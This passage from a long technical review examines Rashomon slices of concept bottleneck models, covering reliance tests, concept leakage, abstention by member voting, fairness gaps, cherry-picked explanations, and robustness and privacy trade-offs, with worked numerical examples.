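The tiger heatmaps suggest that the members rely on very different concepts. For one member, "meat" dominates the SHAP scores. Another relies mainly on "orange" and "claws", and a third combines "orange", "buckteeth" and "stalker" with surroundings such as "jungle" and "forest". But "orange", "stripes" and "stalker" score highly for many members. Feng and colleagues picked the 15 concepts by hand, and the main figure shows the five members whose patterns they found most informative and diverse. Two members drawn at random would probably look more alike.

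The sign-reversal test in the revised version is stronger evidence because it changes the activations and records the effect on the labels. Reversing the same five of eight tiger concepts did not reduce some members' accuracy on tiger images but lowered that of others by up to 99.5 percent.

This contrast can exaggerate the difference in reliance, because reversing the five concepts changes a member's label only when they supply more than half of the predicted species' lead over some other species. Suppose "tiger" leads "lion" by 100 points. If the five concepts supply 60 of those points, reversing their activations turns +60 into −60, so the lead becomes −20 and the member outputs "lion". If they supply only 40, the lead shrinks to 20 and the label doesn't change. A member that gets 45 percent of its lead from these concepts on every image would therefore lose no accuracy, while one that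 gets 55 percent would lose all of it.

Feng and colleagues tested only members of their slice, with no baseline for comparison. Reversing five concepts at once produces combinations that no animal in the data has, and the data don't determine how a classifier should treat those, so CBMs that differ only in their random seeds might also react differently. The test shows that the members differ in reliance but not that the diversity penalty caused it. The first version does give a baseline for SHAP similarity, which averaged 0.20 for the slice on AwA2 and 0.93 for retrained models.

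### Support for "beaver"

The revised version explains its members' reasoning with a photograph of a beaver, using the signs of the activations and the weights. In the caption, Feng and colleagues count an absent concept with a positive weight as support for "beaver". This conflicts with how a linear classifier computes the score, which is a sum of weights times activations:

| Concept | Activation | Weight | Effect on the class score |
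|---|---|---|---|
| present | positive | positive | raises it |
| present | positive | negative | lowers it |
| absent | negative | positive | lowers it |
| absent | negative | negative | raises it |

The caption can be right if "support" is measured relative to an average image, as it is for SHAP. With a weight of 0.5, an activation of −1 and a mean activation of −4, the product is −0.5, but the SHAP score is 0.5 × (−1 + 4) = +1.5. The beaver shows less of the concept than an animal that has it, but more than the average animal in the data. If the activation is below the mean, the SHAP score is negative too. A negative activation and a positive weight are therefore not enough to conclude that the absent concept supports the class.

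A concept's effect on one class score also isn't enough to explain a label, because the model outputs the class with the highest score. Suppose "flippers" has an activation of −2 for the beaver, with a weight of 0.5 for "beaver" and 2 for "seal". The missing flippers lower the "beaver" score by 1 point, but they lower the "seal" score by 4, so they are a good reason to prefer "beaver" to "seal".

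The concept affects the prediction through the difference between the two weights multiplied by the activation, which is (0.5 − 2) × (−2) = +3. Subtracting 1 from both weights gives −0.5 and 1, which leaves this difference and the predictions unchanged. But "flippers" now has a negative weight for "beaver", so by the table its absence raises the score. Two members could therefore seem to use a concept in opposite ways when they use it identically. Subtracting each concept's average weight over all classes before comparing members avoids this, as does comparing how much the concept contributes to one class's lead over another.

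### Where in the network the members differ

The first version compared the models' attention matrices on AwA2. The directions that the matrices stretch most were nearly the same in the early blocks and differed most in the last few of the 12 blocks. Retrained models stayed very similar through most of the network and became only slightly less similar towards the end. Feng and colleagues conclude that the members of a slice recognise simple features in the same way but diverge at higher-level ones.

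Feng and colleagues then tested where separate LoRA matrices have the most effect. They retrained the slice once for each block, giving each member its own matrices in that block and sharing the matrices in all the others. On CIFAR-10, separate matrices in a late block made the members more diverse than separate matrices in an early one, with little change in accuracy. On CUB, the members stayed similar whichever block had the separate matrices. CKA fell slightly for later blocks, and SHAP similarity showed no clear trend.

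With ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, CKA again fell when the separate modules were deeper in the network, but activations and SHAP scores had low similarity wherever the modules were. The members probably still had their own concept heads and label classifiers, which may have been enough to make them differ.

The evidence for later layers is therefore clearest in the AwA2 weights and weaker elsewhere. It also doesn't show what kind of disagreement the later layers produce. A change in the last few blocks could make a member detect stripes from different visual evidence or make the same evidence count for more.

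### Concept leakage

Differences in strength can also carry hidden information. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatments from a biopsy. One of its concepts is tumour grade, which describes how aggressive the tumour looks under the microscope. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but the model has no concept for this. If the input contains clues about spread, the model can learn to encode them in the exact activation for tumour grade. A doctor who corrects the grade then unknowingly changes the hidden information too.

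Leakage matters for a Rashomon slice because it can make members seem to reason differently when they don't. Parisini and colleagues use a toy task in which the label is 1 if at least one of two concepts is present. Suppose that each concept is present in half of the images, independently of the other, and that a member has these activations:

| Concept 1 | Concept 2 | Label | Activation 1 | Activation 2 |
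|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 1 | +4 | +4 |
| present | absent | 1 | +4 | −4 |
| absent | present | 1 | −1 | +4 |
| absent | absent | 0 | −4 | −4 |

Every sign is correct, so concept accuracy is 100 percent. But when concept 1 is absent, activation 1 also encodes whether concept 2 is present. The classifier can output 1 whenever activation 1 is above −2.5 and get every label right without using activation 2. A SHAP analysis would show that this member relies only on concept 1.

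A second member could do the reverse and store everything in activation 2. The two would agree on every concept and every label, but their SHAP similarity would be 0. Both would compute the label from the same two facts and differ only in which activation stores the result, even though they would appear to have found different ways to be right.

The diversity penalty might encourage this. It rewards members for having different activations, while the concept loss keeps most of the signs correct. Members can satisfy both by moving information from one activation to another.

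Parisini and colleagues measure leakage with mutual information, written I, which is the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Entropy, written H, is the amount there is to know about a quantity. For concept i, let cᵢ be the true label, aᵢ the activation and y the class. The concept-task leakage of concept i is

CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(aᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

This is how much more the activation reveals about the class than the true concept does, as a share of everything there is to know about the class. For two concepts i and j, the inter-concept leakage is

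ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(aᵢ; aⱼ) / √(H(aᵢ) H(aⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ) / √(H(cᵢ) H(cⱼ)))

In the toy task, the label has an entropy of 0.81 bits. The true concept 1 provides 0.31 bits of information about the label and activation 1 provides all 0.81, so CTL₁ is the difference of 0.50 bits divided by 0.81, or about 0.62. ICL measures how much more information the activations provide about each other than the true concepts do. The true concepts are independent, but activation 1 provides half a bit of information about activation 2, which gives an ICL of about 0.41.

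Accuracy can't detect this. Parisini and colleagues trained CBMs on artificial datasets and chose pairs that were almost equally accurate. They then replaced all the predicted concepts with the true ones. The last column shows how much worse each model's classifier did on the true concepts than a classifier trained on them:

| Dataset | Input to the classifier | λ | Concept accuracy | Label accuracy | Shortfall on true concepts (percentage points) |
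|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularToy | probabilities | 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 |
| TabularToy | raw activations | 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30 |
| dSprites | raw activations | 5 | 99.3% | 96.5% | 0 |
| dSprites | raw activations | 0.5 | 99.2% | 96.5% | 14 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities | 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 3dshapes | probabilities | 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67 |

The revised version's membership test counts wrong labels and wrong concepts, so it could not distinguish the two models in any of these pairs, but the leakage scores could. Across many models, a higher CTL also correlated with a larger shortfall (0.72 on CUB and 0.49 on HAM10000).

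### The leakage test on AwA2

In the revised version, Feng and colleagues applied these scores to their AwA2 slice. For comparison, they used models that also had LoRA matrices but were trained without the diversity penalty.

| | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| concept-task leakage | 0.157 | 0.184 |
| inter-concept leakage | 0.038 | 0.044 |

The penalty shows no sign of having increased leakage on this dataset. It may have reduced it, but Parisini and colleagues propose ranking two models by leakage only when there is statistical confidence in the differences, which the averages alone don't provide.

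Leakage is still considerable in both groups. If the 50 species were equally common, the entropy of the class would be log₂ 50, or 5.6 bits, and 0.157 of that is about 0.9 bits per concept. This is how much information an activation carries, on average, about the species beyond what its concept's true label provides. It is almost as much as the label itself could carry, since a yes-or-no label holds at most 1 bit.

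Some of this extra information may be harmless. A zebra's stripes are more obvious than an okapi's, so a higher activation for the zebra would be reasonable. It still counts as leakage because it helps to identify the species. The scores don't distinguish such differences of degree from information that has nothing to do with stripes.

They also don't rule out that leakage explains the differences in reliance. The two members in the toy task have the same average scores, even though they store the leaked information in different places. An average over 85 concepts can hide heavy leakage in the few that a member depends on most. Parisini and colleagues suggest weighting the average when some concepts matter more than others.

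Some evidence suggests that leakage varies between concepts. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand et al., 2026) trained a CBM to sort news articles by topic from a photograph and a short text. The concepts that the CBM detected worst had significantly more concept-task leakage than the others, and concepts with more concept-task leakage also tended to have more inter-concept leakage. The finding comes from one dataset, with concept labels produced by pretrained models. If it also holds for images of animals and birds, a member's reliance on a concept is most suspect when the member predicts that concept poorly.

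A stricter test would give each label classifier only yes-or-no concept values. Parisini and colleagues call a model that works this way a hard CBM if its two parts were also trained independently. Such a model has no leakage by construction, and its measured CTL and ICL were close to zero. The test could keep the encoders of a slice, train new classifiers on the true concepts, and check whether equally accurate members can still differ in reliance when they receive only the signs. On AwA2, where members can disagree on at most about two signs per image, nearly all the remaining differences would be in the classifiers.

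### Do the models detect the named concepts?

Even without leakage, a model can predict a concept correctly without detecting it in the image. The encoder could recognise the species and output the concepts that usually go with it. AwA2 makes this easy because every image of a species has the same concept labels.

The accuracy figures fit this explanation as well as they fit real detection. In the first version, the slice misclassified about 3.8 percent of the AwA2 test images. If it looked up the concepts of whatever species it recognised, and a wrongly chosen species shared three quarters of its concepts with the right one, it would get a quarter of the concepts wrong on those images. Its concept accuracy would then be about 99.1 percent, close to the actual 98.9 percent.

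Separating the two explanations requires images in which a familiar species has an unfamiliar concept. Bader and colleagues built SUB, a benchmark of 38,400 such images, generated for 33 CUB bird species. Each image changes one attribute, for example by giving a blue jay a yellow crown instead of a blue one.

Image generators tend to ignore requests for a blue jay with a yellow crown and draw an ordinary blue jay. Bader and colleagues therefore generated two pictures at once, one of the blue jay and one of a bird that is easy to draw with a yellow crown. They tied the two together in the early steps, gradually let them separate, and then discarded the second picture. A vision-language model checked the results, and people checked a sample, judging 98.9 percent of its changed attributes correct.

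A standard jointly trained CBM had a concept accuracy of 96.9 percent on the ordinary CUB test images. On SUB, it detected the new attribute only 34.3 percent of the time, while people chose the right attribute 94.0 percent of the time. The best CBM that Bader and colleagues tested represents each concept with vectors instead of a single number, and it detected the new attribute 45.7 percent of the time. In the blue jay example, the CBM predicted exactly the concepts of an ordinary blue jay.

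Bader and colleagues emphasise that all the CBMs scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, but a model that answers "absent" too often would also score below 50 percent. The errors on the removed attribute are better evidence. The standard CBM still predicted that attribute in 46 percent of cases, more often than it detected its replacement. Part of the drop could also come from the switch from photographs to generated images, although a separate bird classifier reliably recognised the 33 species in generated pictures.

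Training on labels for each image instead of each species did not solve the problem in the SUB experiments. It lowered detection of the new attribute to 27.1 percent, although the model also predicted the removed attribute less often. CLIP, which supplies the concept labels for CIFAR-10, also often missed the new attribute. When choosing among the attributes in a group, its larger version picked the new one 45.5 percent of the time and the removed one about 27 percent of the time. The concept labels for CIFAR-10 may therefore already reflect the kind of object in the picture more than its visible properties.

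Bader and colleagues tested single CBMs, so their results don't directly measure any Rashomon slice. But if the members of a slice also infer concepts from the species, their agreement about a tiger's stripes doesn't independently confirm that the stripes are visible. Differences in reliance would also mean less, because a member that relies on "stripes" and one that relies on "orange" would both have recognised a tiger first, then used different concepts associated with tigers. The sign-reversal test can't detect this because it changes the activations but not the photograph.

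A model can hardly avoid working this way for AwA2 concepts that are barely visible, such as "hunter", "stalker" and, from the beaver example, "timid", which describes temperament. "Meat" and "plankton" describe what an animal eats. Feng and colleagues suggest that a member may rely on "meat" for tigers because tiger photographs often contain signs of predation, but the encoder may only need to recognise an animal that eats meat. Editing photographs could show whether members detect "stripes" or "orange", but it can't test "timid" in the same way because there is no visible feature to replace.

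## What can such a set be used for, and what can go wrong?

An expert who distrusts the reasoning of a single CBM can correct its concepts image by image or ask for a new model. With a slice, the expert can also switch to another member. In the first version of their paper, Feng and colleagues suggest finding members that depend on spurious correlations and picking the member whose reasoning best matches that of people in the field.

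### Avoiding a suspect concept

In the tiger heatmaps, one member relied mainly on "meat" and another on "orange" and "claws". Someone classifying zoo photographs, which rarely show prey, would probably prefer the second. Before deploying the second member, they should reverse the sign of "meat" on test images and count how many labels change, because a small SHAP score for one tiger doesn't show that the concept has no effect on predictions for other images.

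Reading the members also takes work, since ten members with 85 concepts each have 850 SHAP scores for a single class. People may be too strict, as they were in the user study of Proto-RSet. Rejecting one concept isn't enough when others carry the same information. For example, a member that ignores "jungle" may rely on "forest" or "bush" instead.

More seriously, the membership test can exclude the model that the expert wants. Waterbirds is a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds over water and most landbirds over land. Suppose that a classifier using both bird and background mislabels 3 percent of the validation images, and one using only the bird mislabels 8 percent. If both predict the concepts equally well, the difference is 0.05, which exceeds the tolerance of 0.03. The bird-only model, which the expert wants, is then outside the Rashomon set, so no slice will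 contain it.

The alternative is to remove the concept and retrain. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models Through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) have an expert look at a CBM's explanations and mark the concepts it shouldn't use. Deleting these concepts isn't enough. On Waterbirds, they found that a baseline retraining method replaced the deleted concepts with new spurious ones, as one would expect when concepts are redundant.

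Their retraining method, CBDebug, therefore also changes what the model learns from the images. It turns the expert's verdict on a concept into an additional label for each image. Standard methods for reducing bias can then use these labels to make the shortcut less useful, for example by giving some images more weight. Suppose that 95 of 100 waterbird photographs show water and 5 show land. If each of the 5 land photographs counts 19 times as much, both backgrounds have the same total weight among the waterbirds. Balancing the landbird photographs in the same way makes the background uninformative about the label.

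CBDebug also adds new training images aimed at the unwanted concepts. Afterwards, concepts relevant to the task replaced the spurious ones in a post-hoc CBM, which adds a concept layer to an already trained network. In PIP-Net, which classifies images by learned parts, bird concepts replaced two land concepts that had dominated the predictions. Enouen and Galhotra report significantly better results than with earlier retraining methods, using both human and automated feedback.

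A slice is enough when models can use other concepts in place of the suspect one and be just as accurate. If the shortcut makes models more accurate on the available data, as in the invented Waterbirds case, the data or the loss has to change first. Training a slice afterwards on the reweighted images could still show which concepts the models rely on.

### Fairness among ten face classifiers

Someone could also choose a member for its fairness. In the revised version, Feng and colleagues report an equal-opportunity gap for each of ten members on CelebA, and the gaps range from 0.001 to 0.059. The revised version doesn't define the gap. The usual definition for two groups, A and B, is

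gap = | P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, A) − P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, B) |

where y is the true label, ŷ the predicted one, and 1 the favourable outcome. If a model recognises 80 percent of the qualified applicants in one group and 74.1 percent in the other, the gap is 0.059. CelebA has 256 composite classes and no obvious favourable outcome, so the numbers are hard to interpret without knowing which label and which groups they refer to.

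Choosing the member with a gap of 0.001 would sacrifice little accuracy, since all ten are about equally accurate, but it may improve fairness less than it appears to, because part of the range in measured gaps is probably sampling error. Suppose that each group has 1,000 relevant test images, and that every member recognises about 80 percent of them and has a true gap of 0.03. The standard error of each measured gap is then about 0.018. Among ten independent measurements, the highest and lowest would typically differ by about three standard errors, or 0.055, which is nearly the whole reported range. Real members make many of the same errors on the same images, so noise would separate their measured gaps less than this. With fewer images per group, it would separate them more.

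Choosing the member with the smallest gap introduces a bias, because its gap may be small partly by chance. If the same images are used to choose a member and report its gap, the reported gap will be too small. In the invented example, the chosen member would have a gap near zero on these images and about 0.03 on new ones. Choosing on validation images and reporting the gap on test images avoids this problem.

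Even if the members truly differ in fairness, the diversity penalty may not be the cause. The revised version doesn't report a comparable range for models that differ only in their random seeds. In the first version, retrained models disagreed on CelebA labels for 34 percent of images, compared with 24 percent for slice members, so their fairness may vary at least as much. If it does, retraining ten times and picking the fairest model would work just as well.

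Equal opportunity also covers only one kind of error. A model can recognise qualified people equally well in both groups and still give undeserved favourable labels to one group more often. The gap can be small because the model performs equally badly on both groups, which is a real possibility on a task as hard as CelebA.

### Abstaining when members disagree

A slice can be useful without anyone choosing a member, because disagreement between members is a sign that the answer is uncertain. In 2024, Joren and colleagues proposed conceptual safeguards, which make a CBM abstain when it is too uncertain about an input and ask a person to confirm important concepts. These safeguards measure uncertainty by drawing random samples from a single model. Feng and colleagues object that such samples often reflect small variations on one way of reasoning, so they use the members of a slice instead.

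For each image, their procedure works roughly as follows:

1. Every member outputs a label, and all votes count equally.
2. If the share of votes for the leading label reaches a threshold τ, the system outputs that label.
3. If not, an expert states whether certain concepts are present in the image.
4. The members that predicted these concepts well gain weight, and the system counts the votes again. It then outputs a label, asks about more concepts, or abstains once the expert has answered B questions.

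The new weight of member m is

wₘ = exp(−ℓₘ) / Σₖ exp(−ℓₖ)

where ℓₘ is the member's loss on the confirmed concepts. Suppose that τ is 0.9 and that two of three members output "tiger" for a photograph. The share for "tiger" is 0.67, so the system asks the expert, who confirms the stripes. With invented losses, the second count looks like this:

| Member | Vote | Concept loss | exp(−loss) | New weight |
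|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | tiger | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| B | tiger | 0.2 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| C | lion | 2.0 | 0.14 | 0.07 |

Member C gave the stripes a probability of only 14 percent. The share for "tiger" rises to 0.93, and the system outputs "tiger". If the loss is cross-entropy, exp(−loss) is the probability that the member gave to the expert's answer, so the rule is the same as Bayes' rule with equal starting weights.

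When the expert confirms several concepts, the published formula doesn't specify whether to add or average the losses on them. If the members had the losses in the table on each of three concepts, adding would raise the share for "tiger" to 0.998. Averaging would leave it at 0.93 however many such concepts the expert confirmed, so the system could never reach a threshold of 0.95 this way.

In the formula, each member still votes based on its own predicted concepts, so member C still votes for "lion", but with less weight. An ordinary intervention would instead correct C's activation for "stripes", which might change its vote. Combining the two would make fuller use of the expert's answer.

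The rule can also give one member more weight than another when neither has made a mistake. Suppose two members both detect stripes and orange in a tiger, one with activations of 4 for stripes and 0.5 for orange, and the other with the reverse. If the expert confirms the stripes, the first member gets 61 percent of their combined weight, whereas confirming the orange gives the second member that share. The diversity penalty encourages such differences in strength, so the choice of which concept to ask about can influence the final label.

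Feng and colleagues report results for one class from HAM10000 and one from AwA2, the beaver. On the beaver class, they compared the slice with a safeguard based on a single CBM and one based on models with different seeds. Across a range of thresholds and budgets, the slice labeled more of the images, needed fewer confirmed concepts, and its labels were more accurate.

A method that returns more labels is not necessarily a better safeguard. Ten identical copies of one model would always agree, so they would label every image without consulting the expert. In the first version, two slice members disagreed on 2.7 percent of the AwA2 test images and two retrained models on 7.6 percent, so the slice would be expected to reach a given threshold more often, which also means fewer questions. The slice's members were also more accurate individually (96.2 percent against 93.1), which probably explains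 some of the slice's higher accuracy. A fairer test would adjust each method's threshold until all methods return labels for the same share of images, and then compare their accuracy.

An evaluation limited to beavers also can't measure how often the system misclassifies other animals as beavers. Voting can't reveal an error that all members share, such as one caused by their common backbone or faulty concept labels. The expert's answers presumably came from the dataset, so the test doesn't show how well the procedure works when the expert is sometimes wrong.

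Feng and colleagues left DivEnsemble out of this comparison because its members share an encoder and so predict the same concepts. Reweighting them would have no effect, but their label classifiers can still disagree, so DivEnsemble could have served as a baseline that votes and abstains without reweighting. That comparison would have shown how much using different encoders contributes.

### Similar species

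Members of a slice could also vote without an expert, as in an ordinary ensemble. This might help with classes that are easy to confuse, because members that rely on different concepts may make different mistakes. The revised version examines a pair of birds and a pair of cats. For the birds, it reports:

| Species | Rashomon slice | Models with different seeds |
|---|---|---|
| indigo bunting | 92.0% | 88.7% |
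| blue grosbeak | 81.3% | 72.7% |

These figures are probably the average accuracy of the individual members, not the accuracy of their vote, since Feng and colleagues label them "Avg Acc". The arithmetic also fits an average. The standard CUB test set has about 30 images of each species, and a vote on 30 buntings could be right 90.0 or 93.3 percent of the time, but not 92.0. Ten members classifying 30 images make 300 predictions, and the four percentages correspond to 276, 244, 266 and 218 correct predictions.

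On this reading, the members of the slice are better on average at recognising the two species, but the table doesn't show that combining the members helps. The larger difference, for the grosbeak, is 2.6 photographs per member. CUB has 200 species, and some would show a difference of this size by chance. The result would be stronger evidence if Feng and colleagues had chosen the pair before looking at the accuracies, or reported the average over all easily confused pairs.

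A vote also has a drawback that ordinary ensembles don't. A person who asks why the system predicted "indigo bunting" would get up to ten explanations, some from members that predicted another species. Combined predictors such as CREDENCE have a similar problem.

### Convenient explanations

Anyone free to choose a member can choose one for bad reasons. Suppose a bank uses one member of a slice to reject a loan application, and the applicant demands an explanation. The bank could search the slice for a member that also rejects the application but relies on more respectable concepts, and present that member's explanation. The explanation would be correct for that member, but a different model made the decision.

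Feng and colleagues mention the risk of such cherry-picking. Their method makes it easier, since a more diverse slice of the Rashomon set offers more explanations for the same label. Honest users face a milder form of the problem. A doctor who sees three rationales for a diagnosis of dermatofibroma may trust the one that matches their own opinion, even though the models behind all three learned from the same images and may share a mistake.

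Choosing a member before deployment can be dishonest too. In a 2022 paper on model multiplicity, Black, Raghavan and Barocas warned that the freedom to choose among equally accurate models could hide intentional discrimination. A developer could pick the model that treats some group worst and defend the choice by citing the model's accuracy.

Several precautions would make this harder. The operator can write down the rule for choosing a member before looking at individual cases, and record which member makes each decision. The operator can also state in each explanation how many members reach the same label and how many of them rely on the concept it names. If only one member in ten relies on "pinkish tone", the reader learns that the diagnosis doesn't depend on that concept. But outsiders can check such statements only if they have access to the slice.

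### Arbitrary decisions

Black and colleagues also point out that, even when everyone is honest, it is hard to justify a worse outcome to someone whom an equally accurate model would have treated better. Heilmann and colleagues, who study systems that several organisations train together, argue that people should be able to find out whether equally good models disagree about their case, because that gives them grounds to contest the decision.

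One reply is that the problem exists even if nobody builds a slice. A developer who trains a single model also makes arbitrary choices, such as which random seed to use, but can't see whom they affect. For this reason, Heilmann and colleagues use multiplicity as a diagnostic. If models disagree especially often about one group, the data probably contain too little information about that group.

Voting reduces the arbitrariness but doesn't remove it. Suppose 60 percent of all good models would approve an applicant. A single model drawn at random would reject the applicant 40 percent of the time, and a majority vote of eleven independently drawn models would still do so about 25 percent of the time. The training loss deliberately spreads out the members of a slice, so they aren't a random draw and their vote doesn't estimate what most good models would decide. A slice with a different diversity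 weight could reach a different majority.

If a person decides the cases on which the models disagree, the outcome doesn't depend on which model was chosen. However, people with unusual cases then wait longer and face more scrutiny. Learning how the people affected see such trade-offs requires empirical research. Meyer and colleagues studied perceptions of multiplicity and fairness in 2025.

### Robustness and privacy

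Sharing a slice also has consequences for security. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, studied them, mostly using small decision trees. (Three of the four researchers also worked on the Rashomon slice. The dropout method from 2024 is by a different Hsu.)

In an adversarial attack, someone makes small changes to inputs so that a model misclassifies them. If an attack succeeds against the deployed model, the operator of a Rashomon set can switch to another good model without retraining, but this only helps if the two models disagree on the attacked inputs. Let L be a model's error rate on these inputs and H the share of them on which models f₁ and f₂ give different labels. Then

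| L(f₁) − L(f₂) | ≤ H(f₁, f₂)

If the deployed model misclassifies 80 percent of the attacked inputs, a replacement that disagrees with it on 10 percent of them misclassifies at least 70 percent.

For linear models, how well the replacement resists the attack depends on the angle between its weights w₂ and the deployed model's weights w₁. Suppose the attacker can move each input by a distance η. The most damaging move is directly against w₁, which lowers the deployed model's score for the correct class by η‖w₁‖. The same move lowers the replacement's score by η‖w₂‖ cos(w₁, w₂). If the two weight vectors have the same norm and a cosine similarity of 0.2, the attack lowers the replacement's score by a fifth as much.

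Hsu and colleagues tested this by listing the changes to inputs that would fool the best tree in a Rashomon set and trying them on the other trees. Trees that disagreed more with the best one on the original data generally classified more of the changed inputs correctly.

It isn't clear how much of this carries over to a slice of CBMs. Its members seldom disagree on ordinary images but may disagree more often on unusual ones, as the two tiger classifiers do on the white tiger. However, they share a frozen backbone, so a change in the images that distorts the backbone's features could cause errors in all of them.

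The same diversity weakens privacy. Hsu and colleagues trained trees on 100 records and gave up to 200 of the trees to a program that tried to reconstruct the records. The program made fewer errors when the trees differed strongly than when they were close to the best tree. Releasing more trees made the records easier to reconstruct but also improved the chance that one tree would stay accurate under attack. For each unit that reconstruction error fell, accuracy under attack rose by about two units on COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, and by about one on FICO, a credit dataset. Small neural networks showed a similar trade-off.

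Finding out whether a particular person was in the data is a weaker attack than reconstructing records, and Hsu and colleagues have a more reassuring result about it for large datasets. If K of n records change, every model's error rate changes by at most K/n, and so does the lowest error rate in the class. Every model in the old Rashomon set therefore belongs to the new one if the tolerance rises from ε to ε + 2K/n, an increase of 0.002 for one record in 1,000. The complete set would be almost the same with or without any one person, so it reveals little about them.

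The argument doesn't apply to a slice in the same way. A slice consists of a few specific models, and training on slightly different data could produce ten others, even if all of them would have been in the Rashomon sets for both datasets. Someone who obtains the weights of these models has more information about the training data than someone who has only a list of all acceptable models. This hardly matters for public photographs of birds, but it could matter for a hospital's own images of skin lesions.

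Hsu and colleagues suggest that organisations keep a diverse set for internal use and limit how much of it they publish, for instance to a few representative models. This conflicts with the precautions against cherry-picking, because the organisation would decide which models are representative. Giving an independent auditor confidential access would ease the conflict, since the auditor could check the choice without the organisation publishing the whole set.

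### Leaving fewer explanations to choose from

The opposite response to the Rashomon effect is to add requirements during training so that fewer models qualify. In the toy tiger example, the mixture with share t has weight t for "stripes" and 1 − t for each of "orange" and "forest". If an expert requires a weight of zero for "forest", t must be 1, so this one requirement leaves only the classifier that uses stripes alone.

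A mistaken requirement affects the choice of model just as much as a correct one. If the expert forbids "stripes", only t = 0 is left, and that model calls a fox in a forest a tiger. Accuracy doesn't reveal the mistake, so both approaches depend on what the expert knows. With a slice, the expert can at least see the alternatives before ruling any out.

Requirements can also be hard to specify. In Bortolotti and colleagues' odd-or-even experiment, the model became reliable on new kinds of pair only when it had labels for all concepts and was trained on the correct rule. Anyone can write down the rule for arithmetic, but a complete rule for skin lesions would have to map 139 concepts to seven diagnoses, and having it would make the label classifier unnecessary.

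Madsen and colleagues build more general requirements into training. Their language model, Steerling-8B, scores each possible word by an exact sum of contributions, most of which they want to come from named concepts. One can therefore read off a concept's contribution without approximation. Training also hides words at random, so one can later test an explanation by removing a word without giving the model an unfamiliar kind of input. A user can change the output by strengthening or suppressing a concept.

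The loss in performance seems modest. Madsen and colleagues report that the model came within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similarly sized open models trained with roughly 2 to 16 times as much computation. In smaller experiments, the disadvantage stayed about constant as they increased the computation, and measures of interpretability improved.

These requirements are meant to make an explanation faithful to its model, but other explanations could still meet them. Many concepts in the model's large library will overlap, so two models could satisfy every requirement while relying on different concepts. To check whether this happens, one could train the model several times with different seeds and compare the concept contributions. That would take a lot of compute for a model of this size, though small added matrices like those in a Rashomon slice might make it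 practical.

Researchers can also alternate between the two approaches. A slice shows an expert where equally accurate models rely on different concepts, and researchers can turn the expert's objections into requirements for the next round of training, much as CBDebug turns them into labels for images. If a new slice still contains models that rely on the unwanted concept or a close substitute, the requirement was too weak. If no model meets the original accuracy threshold, the researchers' model class contains no equally accurate alternative for these data.
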